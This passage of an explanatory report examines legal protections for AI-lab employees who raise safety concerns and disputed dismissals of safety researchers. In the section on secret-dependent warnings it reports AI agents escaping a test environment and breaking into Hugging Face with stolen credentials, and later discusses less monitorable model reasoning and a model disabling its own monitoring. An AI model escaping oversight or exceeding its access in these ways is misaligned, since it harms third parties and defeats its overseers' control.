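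Many researchers at AI developers would qualify, though team leaders may count as supervisors. A bigger obstacle is that the right probably does not cover statements that are mostly about a danger to the public. Joan would be describing working conditions if she said that Calder's testers worked eighty-hour weeks and were missing problems, but mostly a public danger if she said that the model could help someone build a weapon.

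The ruling is also easy to undo. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the official guidance on it. In April 2026 the board applied the ruling again, but only because it lacked the three-member majority it traditionally needs to overturn a precedent, according to the law firm Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now*. The Senate then confirmed a third Republican member. On 26 August the general counsel, Crystal Carey, asked the board to overrule *McLaren Macomb*, according to another law firm, Benesch.

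Law360's *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions* reports that by late September the board had made its first reversal of a Biden-era precedent, on employees' outbursts at work. Anyone deciding whether to speak should assume that *McLaren Macomb* may not last. An individual written release would survive a reversal.

### California's SB 53 and other state law

California's SB 53, the first US state law written for developers of the most capable AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars these developers from making or enforcing a contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. The danger must arise from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

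Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as much higher than the one in federal law for government employees. But SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53, and it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In Jacob Hilton's example, a company breaks its own testing policy without breaking any law. Under SB 53, however, a large developer in California that ignored its published framework in 2026 could be breaking the law, and an employee responsible for managing those risks could report it.

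SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team might not be covered. Its definition of a covered employee does not mention former employees, and the law does not protect disclosures to the press.

Older state law may fill some of the gaps. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports Kohn's view that about 45 states, including California, let people sue if their dismissal offends public policy. He argues that this should protect someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe even if no one broke a law. But Sayidali and colleagues write that most states protect only reports of legal violations. Kohn may be right, but a cautious employee would not want to be the test case. His argument also mainly helps people who lose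 their jobs, and a former employee facing a non-disparagement claim has already left.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security flaw that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger. They would need only a reasonable belief that they were right. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages, plus damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into arbitration.

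In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft law on AI contained similar protections. None of these proposals had become law by 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen them.

AIWI supports the bill but wants changes. In its analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object to the wording on a failure to respond, because an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. The company could cite almost any response as proof that it had acted. They also note that the bill does not cover violations of state laws such as SB 53, or researchers at outside organisations that test models for a developer without being paid by it.

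The bill has another gap on non-disparagement clauses. It would stop a company from enforcing a clause against someone who had made a protected report, but it would not stop the company from writing one. Many signers would see only the contract and never learn that the law overrode part of it. Gitau and colleagues recommend a ban modelled on Rule 21F-17, under which the clause itself could be a violation, as it was for Foot Locker.

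They also want protection for public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. The current bill doesn't provide it. Joan would be protected if she told a Senate committee that Calder had ignored a dangerous test result, but Calder could still rely on her contract if she told a newspaper. In this respect the bill is much narrower than the last-resort principle in the Right to Warn letter.

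### The European Union

The EU whistleblower directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2021, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. It also covers people who have left a job or applied for one, and they cannot sign away its protection. Under the EU's AI Act, the directive is due to cover breaches of that Act from 2 August 2026.

As with SB 53, the requirement that a report concern a broken law is less restrictive than it sounds, because the AI Act turned some safety practices into legal duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public and report serious incidents. An employee who saw her company skip that assessment could report a breach. An employee who thought the company had followed every rule but was still building something too dangerous would probably have no protection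 under the directive. It is also uncertain how much the directive would help a researcher whose contract and workplace are in California.

### UK protected disclosures and the November 2026 announcement

Of these laws, Britain's gives the most protection to workers who warn about dangers that break no law. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, as well as about crimes and breaches of legal duties, if she reasonably believes the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger can be outside the United Kingdom. The Act voids any contract term, including a lifelong ban on criticism like the one in some Google DeepMind contracts, to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

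The conditions become stricter as the audience widens. Suppose Joan works in Calder's London office and believes the company's model could help people make weapons. She can tell her employer or a lawyer without meeting further conditions. To tell a regulator on the official list, she must reasonably believe her information is substantially true and that the regulator covers the subject.

To tell a newspaper, she must also not be acting for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Normally she must have raised the matter with Calder or the regulator, or reasonably expect retaliation from Calder if she did. If no listed regulator covers the subject, it is enough that she reasonably fears Calder would conceal or destroy the evidence. She does not need to meet any of these last three conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious".

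This resembles the last-resort principle, except that a court or tribunal would decide afterwards whether she was right to go public. That uncertainty would deter a cautious person. Protection also depends on disclosing information, so a general opinion that Calder's leaders don't care about safety may not qualify. Some of Liguori's criticism of Google's military contracts, for example, might count as information about danger to life, but she was also making a moral argument about facts that the press had already reported.

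On 24 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced new limits on non-disclosure agreements (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight*, 2026). From January 2027, these agreements will not stop a victim of crime from speaking to anyone, including the media. New agreements between workers and employers will also be void where they would silence someone who has experienced or seen harassment at work. Thompsons, a law firm for trade unions, explains in *Non-Disclosure Agreements* that the workplace measure also covers non-disparagement clauses.

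Neither change concerns AI safety. A DeepMind engineer could use the new rules to describe harassment by a manager, but not to argue that a model was unsafe or a contract immoral. The UK government also confirms in its factsheet *Non-Disclosure Agreements* that the workplace measure will not apply to past agreements. *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026) could leave the opposite impression, because it states that victims of workplace harassment will be able to report incidents even if they have signed an NDA, without mentioning the limit to new agreements.

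Wynn-Williams welcomed the announcement in her London lecture three days later but wanted much more. "Make it retrospective, ban NDAs, allow people to speak," she said, according to Bot Mutiny. She also argued that AI staff in particular needed protection from contracts that silence them. Google could meet part of that demand without waiting for Parliament by releasing its British staff individually.

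### What legal duties do to the signal

A legal duty makes employees' freedom to speak harder to take back. But careful and careless developers must both comply, so compliance doesn't help outsiders tell them apart, which signaling theory calls pooling. Outsiders learn something about a developer only if it breaks the rule.

A developer can distinguish itself only by granting more than the law requires, and the law now requires more. An anonymous reporting line was voluntary when OpenAI and Anthropic described theirs in 2024. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on their reports. OpenAI published its much longer policy on raising concerns that same month. Parts of the policy go beyond SB 53, such as its coverage of any good-faith concern about harm, but outsiders should give OpenAI less credit for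 the parts that the law now requires.

A law can also make a voluntary release weaker evidence that a developer is careful. In the earlier example, a careful developer expected two damaging criticisms after a release and a careless one expected eight, at a cost of $10 million each. The trust gained was worth $50 million, so only the careful developer released its staff. Suppose a new statute protects reports of serious violations, freeing six of the careless developer's eight critics regardless of their contracts. A release would then add only two critics at either company, costing each $20 million. Both would release their staff even if outsiders, unable to tell them apart, gave each only half as much trust, worth $25 million.

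The public is still better off in this example, because the statute has brought out the six most serious criticisms. But to show it is careful, a developer would have to offer something that would still hurt a careless developer more. For instance, it could give staff a contractual right to criticise lawful decisions in public, or extend that right to people who have already left. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill requires either step. Britain's law comes closer, so the same promise would be weaker evidence of how a developer treats its London staff than of how it treats its San Francisco staff.

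## What a released employee still cannot safely say

Even an irrevocable release leaves the confidentiality agreement in force. A sceptic can therefore argue that it mainly frees former staff to give opinions, which the developer can easily dismiss. The warnings outsiders most need rest on non-public facts, such as test results and incident records, which former staff must still keep secret.

### Do the most useful warnings depend on secrets?

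In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which House Democrats, citing the New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly answered that slower testing would delay the models' release. Outsiders could have used the warning before the break-in, but nobody could have passed it on without revealing internal discussions at OpenAI.

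Other serious problems have come out without help from staff. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki site, which the company reportedly knew about for months (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Departures are also mostly visible to outsiders. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in recent months. But outsiders needed the people who left to explain why, and a non-disparagement clause would have stopped many of them from doing so.

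Confidentiality duties survive a release, but they generally stop covering a fact once it is properly public. In late August 2026, the evaluator METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in. A former employee who is free to criticise OpenAI can discuss everything in that report and explain why it worries her. A release therefore lets employees say more when developers and evaluators publish more.

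Fact and opinion are also hard to separate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research on the risks of AGI (AI that is generally as capable as people). He added that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. His account is partly opinion, but it also describes how OpenAI made decisions, which a broad confidentiality agreement could cover.

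To win a confidentiality claim over a former employee's general criticism, a company would normally have to show that the employee had revealed real information, which would confirm the criticism. Under a non-disparagement clause, it could sue without admitting that anything was true. A release removes this less embarrassing option, so former staff gain some practical freedom to describe the company in general terms, even though the confidentiality agreement has not changed.

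### How much an insider's opinion is worth

An opinion from someone who has seen the evidence is itself evidence. Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that a model built by Calder, the invented developer, did badly in its safety tests. Joan saw the results, has left the company, and is free to criticise it. She would publicly call the model alarming 60% of the time if the tests had gone badly, and 10% of the time if they had gone well. If she does call it alarming, outsiders should raise their estimate from 20% to 60%, even though she hasn't revealed any results. A stranger who knows nothing about the tests might call the model alarming 30% of the time if they had gone badly and 25% if they had gone well, so the same words from him should raise the estimate only to 23%.

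Joan's opinion is valuable only if it depends on what she saw. If she thinks all advanced AI is dangerous and would have called the model alarming half the time even after good results, her warning also raises the belief only to 23%. Listeners can't see the test results, but they can ask whether she used to defend the company and when she changed her mind.

Opinions are also hard to act on precisely. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma posted a two-page letter with footnotes when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Readers could not tell from the letter which safeguard the company should fix. A developer can answer a general warning with a general reassurance. The House Democrats' letter is harder to dismiss because it describes a particular warning and the executives' reply.

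A release does little to free the most specific evidence, as the sceptic says, but what staff can still say is far from worthless. The argument also assumes that staff know which facts are confidential. In the autumn of 2026, three people at OpenAI lost their jobs in a dispute over what was confidential.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days of access, which critics thought was too little.

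On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new OpenAI model called Astra used a design that improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. This matters for safety because developers look for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on keeping that reasoning readable.

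OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. In September, OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. It reportedly found that their chats with him were set to auto-delete. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October.

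The disappearing messages prove little, because many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and it erases messages that could have cleared the three as well as any that could have supported the accusation. OpenAI has not published what it thinks the three shared. Bloomberg, as cited by Nolan, reported that at least some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

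On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Each also posted a short account on social media.

| Researcher | Reason for the dismissal, as the researcher tells it | Defence in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this aloud, not in writing | OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood |
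| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

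The researchers flatly deny that they were the source for The Information. Korbak and colleagues add that the article damaged their work, because they were trying to get companies to agree to limits on models that are hard to monitor. They are more careful about their contacts with outside groups, writing that they do not believe they exceeded their job mandates. Constantin reports a stronger denial, that they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Both statements could be true if Balesni had removed everything confidential from his material, but OpenAI might disagree that he had.

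Their broader complaint is that OpenAI's working norms had shifted. They argue that staff had long worked closely with outside experts, and that if OpenAI could dismiss someone in October for conduct it treated as normal in September, the remaining staff would have to guess what was allowed.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had breached trust by violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI's account differs from the reason Korbak says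 he heard.

The main disagreement is over whether the rules were clear. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns partly supports the researchers, since it does not specify what staff may share with outside safety groups. But the company may well have stricter internal rules that outsiders haven't seen.

OpenAI's motive is harder to judge. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, and the Journal described the three as having campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to scrutiny. But a company investigating a leak would also look first at people who often discussed the leaked subject with outsiders. OpenAI may also have enforced a real rule more strictly against people whose campaign it disliked. Evidence of how it treated staff who sent similar material to suppliers or business partners would help, but none is public.

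When the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. If Wang's account is right, that description fits her case poorly, because she says the reason OpenAI gave her concerned an executive's email. On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The deadline was 13 November, but a letter from individual members cannot compel a reply, and no answer from OpenAI is public.

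A release from a non-disparagement clause could not have saved the three employees' jobs, because they were current employees and OpenAI accused them of mishandling information. But they were free to criticise the company afterwards, and in 2026 they published a letter a week after losing their jobs. Under the exit terms OpenAI used until May 2024, publishing such a letter could have put their vested equity at risk.

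They were also careful about what the letter revealed. They called the designs in The Information's article "supposed", and they made their case about monitoring partly by quoting public remarks by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Readers can learn from the letter that three specialists think OpenAI should not make its models harder to monitor, but not how Astra works.

### Who may receive the facts

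Casar called the three former employees whistleblowers, but they probably do not count as such under the law. Nolan quotes a post by Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who wrote that existing law generally protects Californian whistleblowers from dismissal only if they take their information to the government or law enforcement, or raise it within the company. Taking it to a private third party or the press is not protected. Bullock knew of no law that would protect sharing information with an outside AI safety organisation, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts before judging them.

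Suppose Joan works at Calder in California and finds that its model can switch off its own monitoring. If the danger is serious enough for the law to cover, she could report the result to the state's attorney general and have some protection from dismissal. She would have none if she sent it to METR, even though METR's staff might understand it faster. After she leaves, Calder could still sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and her defence would be much weaker if she had gone to a private group like METR instead of the attorney general.

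There are good reasons for the law to be cautious here. Anyone can set up a safety group, and a private group has no public duty to keep secrets or to use them well. A regulator can also demand more documents and order a company to act, which METR cannot do.

Developers, however, have started inviting outside evaluators in. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would let groups such as METR verify its safety practices, and Altman promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Staff will then talk to evaluators every week as part of their job, but could be sacked for a conversation the company hadn't approved. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside groups. A developer could go further by signing a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator and letting any employee raise safety concerns with that evaluator. This would come close to the independent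 organisation that the Right to Warn signatories wanted.

### Three other disputed dismissals

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, and Silicon UK noted at the time that it was unclear what the company thought they had leaked. Aschenbrenner disputed the accusation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

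Aschenbrenner says his dismissal resulted from a security memo he sent to OpenAI's board. That memo stayed inside the company, but he had also shared the brainstorming document outside it. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking, a reason that would hold even if the memo was entirely proper. A third possible motive was his alliance with Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman.

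In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to release AI erotica on ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. She is not known to have taken those objections outside the company. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

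A former xAI engineer has filed a lawsuit in a California state court, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. These are only allegations, and xAI has not publicly given its side. If he raised the concerns with managers, he has a better legal position than someone who told an outside group, particularly on bias, because discrimination is often illegal. He would still have to persuade the court that he was fired because of his warnings.

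Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation in all these cases. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their job, so almost anyone a company dismisses from a safety role will have raised one recently, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. Their work also makes retaliation easy to hide, because a company can usually find some other fault in a person who handles sensitive material every day.

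When someone is dismissed, the remaining staff have to decide how to behave without knowing whether the company or the former employee is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that when almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation, everyone still at the company learns from that. Wang made the same point more bluntly, writing that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". Even if every dismissal was justified, OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving dismissed employees written reasons and permission to publish them.

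### The case for confidentiality

Developers have serious reasons to keep secrets, including some related to safety. The dismissals at OpenAI followed the arrest of one of its engineers, who is accused of bugging a room where executives held sensitive meetings. Whatever the verdict, a rival company or foreign government would have reason to steal an advanced model's design. If staff could decide for themselves which details to share in private messages, a spy could more easily pass as a concerned employee.

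Some facts are dangerous to publish. If Joan published the steps by which Calder's agents escaped from a test, other people could try the same method on systems that hadn't been fixed yet. A detailed leak about a design that makes a model more capable but harder to monitor would alert the public, but it would also help competitors copy the design. Korbak and colleagues had been trying to prevent a race of that kind, and they complained that the article undermined this work.

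Confidentiality also helps people speak honestly inside a company. Staff who expect to read their words in a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts, which leaves later investigators less to find. Outside evaluators such as METR depend on confidentiality too, because a developer will show them less if it can't trust them or its own staff to keep secrets. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to cut METR's access.

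These reasons justify secrecy about designs, weaknesses and private conversations with customers. They are much less convincing for the facts in the House Democrats' letter. An attacker gains little from learning that two employees thought monitoring was inadequate, or that executives were in a hurry. Secrecy about the German wiki also did little for safety, since the owners of other sites could have used the warning. A typical confidentiality agreement covers all of this information equally.

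A developer could narrow the agreement. Calder might let Joan reveal that a safety test took place, whether the model passed, and whether managers followed the published testing policy, while still forbidding her to reveal how the model works or how to break its safeguards. Some cases would remain difficult. For example, news that a model failed a test of its resistance to hackers might encourage people to attack it, so Calder could ask for a delay while it fixed the problem. But Joan would know in advance that she could eventually report the result.

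### Equity, careers, legal costs and loyalty

A former employee may decide that speaking is too risky even if her release and her confidentiality agreement both allow it. The Right to Warn signatories wrote in 2024 that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", as The Verge Today quotes them. Much of what a critic can lose does not depend on the terms of any agreement.

A released employee who still holds equity has a stake in the company's reputation. Suppose Joan owns Calder shares worth $600,000 and thinks there is a 5% chance that her interview will lower their price by 10%. Her expected loss is $3,000, which would probably not stop her. If she instead thinks there is a 5% chance that Calder will find a way to stop her from ever selling, her expected loss is $30,000, and she might lose most of her savings. The fear of being kept from selling is therefore likely to deter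 a single critic more than the fear of a lower share price, unless she expects to cause a scandal.

A stock market listing would reduce that fear, because former staff could eventually sell their shares without the company's help. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described OpenAI as streamlining before a listing, though the company denied that it had disbanded the team. Until then, people with large holdings have a reason to wait before speaking, since bad publicity could delay the listing or lower the share price. Some may speak more freely once they have sold.

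Former employees probably have less to fear from references than people expect, because many American employers confirm only job titles and dates. A public accusation is much worse, because it is easy to find and can be hard to answer. Anyone who searches for Korbak, Balesni or Wang will find OpenAI's statement that they broke its rules, and the company has not published details for them to rebut.

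A former employee can criticise an AI company and still work in the field. Jan Leike joined Anthropic after he wrote that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. But Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had an obvious use for him. A person who criticises the whole industry, or whom a former employer accuses of leaking, may find fewer companies willing to hire them.

The field is also small. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive people. Organisations that test models need developers' cooperation, so they might hesitate to hire someone a large developer has publicly called untrustworthy, even if they believed her.

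Legal advice is another expense. Before 2024 a lawyer could have told a former OpenAI employee simply not to criticise the company. A released employee needs more detailed advice, because the lawyer has to consider whether each sentence reveals something confidential. Calder can also send Joan a warning letter for far less than it would cost her to fight a lawsuit. She may then cut the two or three most informative sentences from her interview, and listeners won't know that she did.

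Loyalty can keep former staff quiet even when nobody threatens them. They may still believe in the company's mission, or fear that criticism will hurt friends who are trying to improve the company from inside. Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that OpenAI had been much more than a job for them and that they were proud of their work there. They addressed the letter to the company's safety bodies, praised their former colleagues and asked OpenAI to share it widely among staff. They had already lost their jobs, so loyalty to the people who remained was probably also a reason they wrote it.
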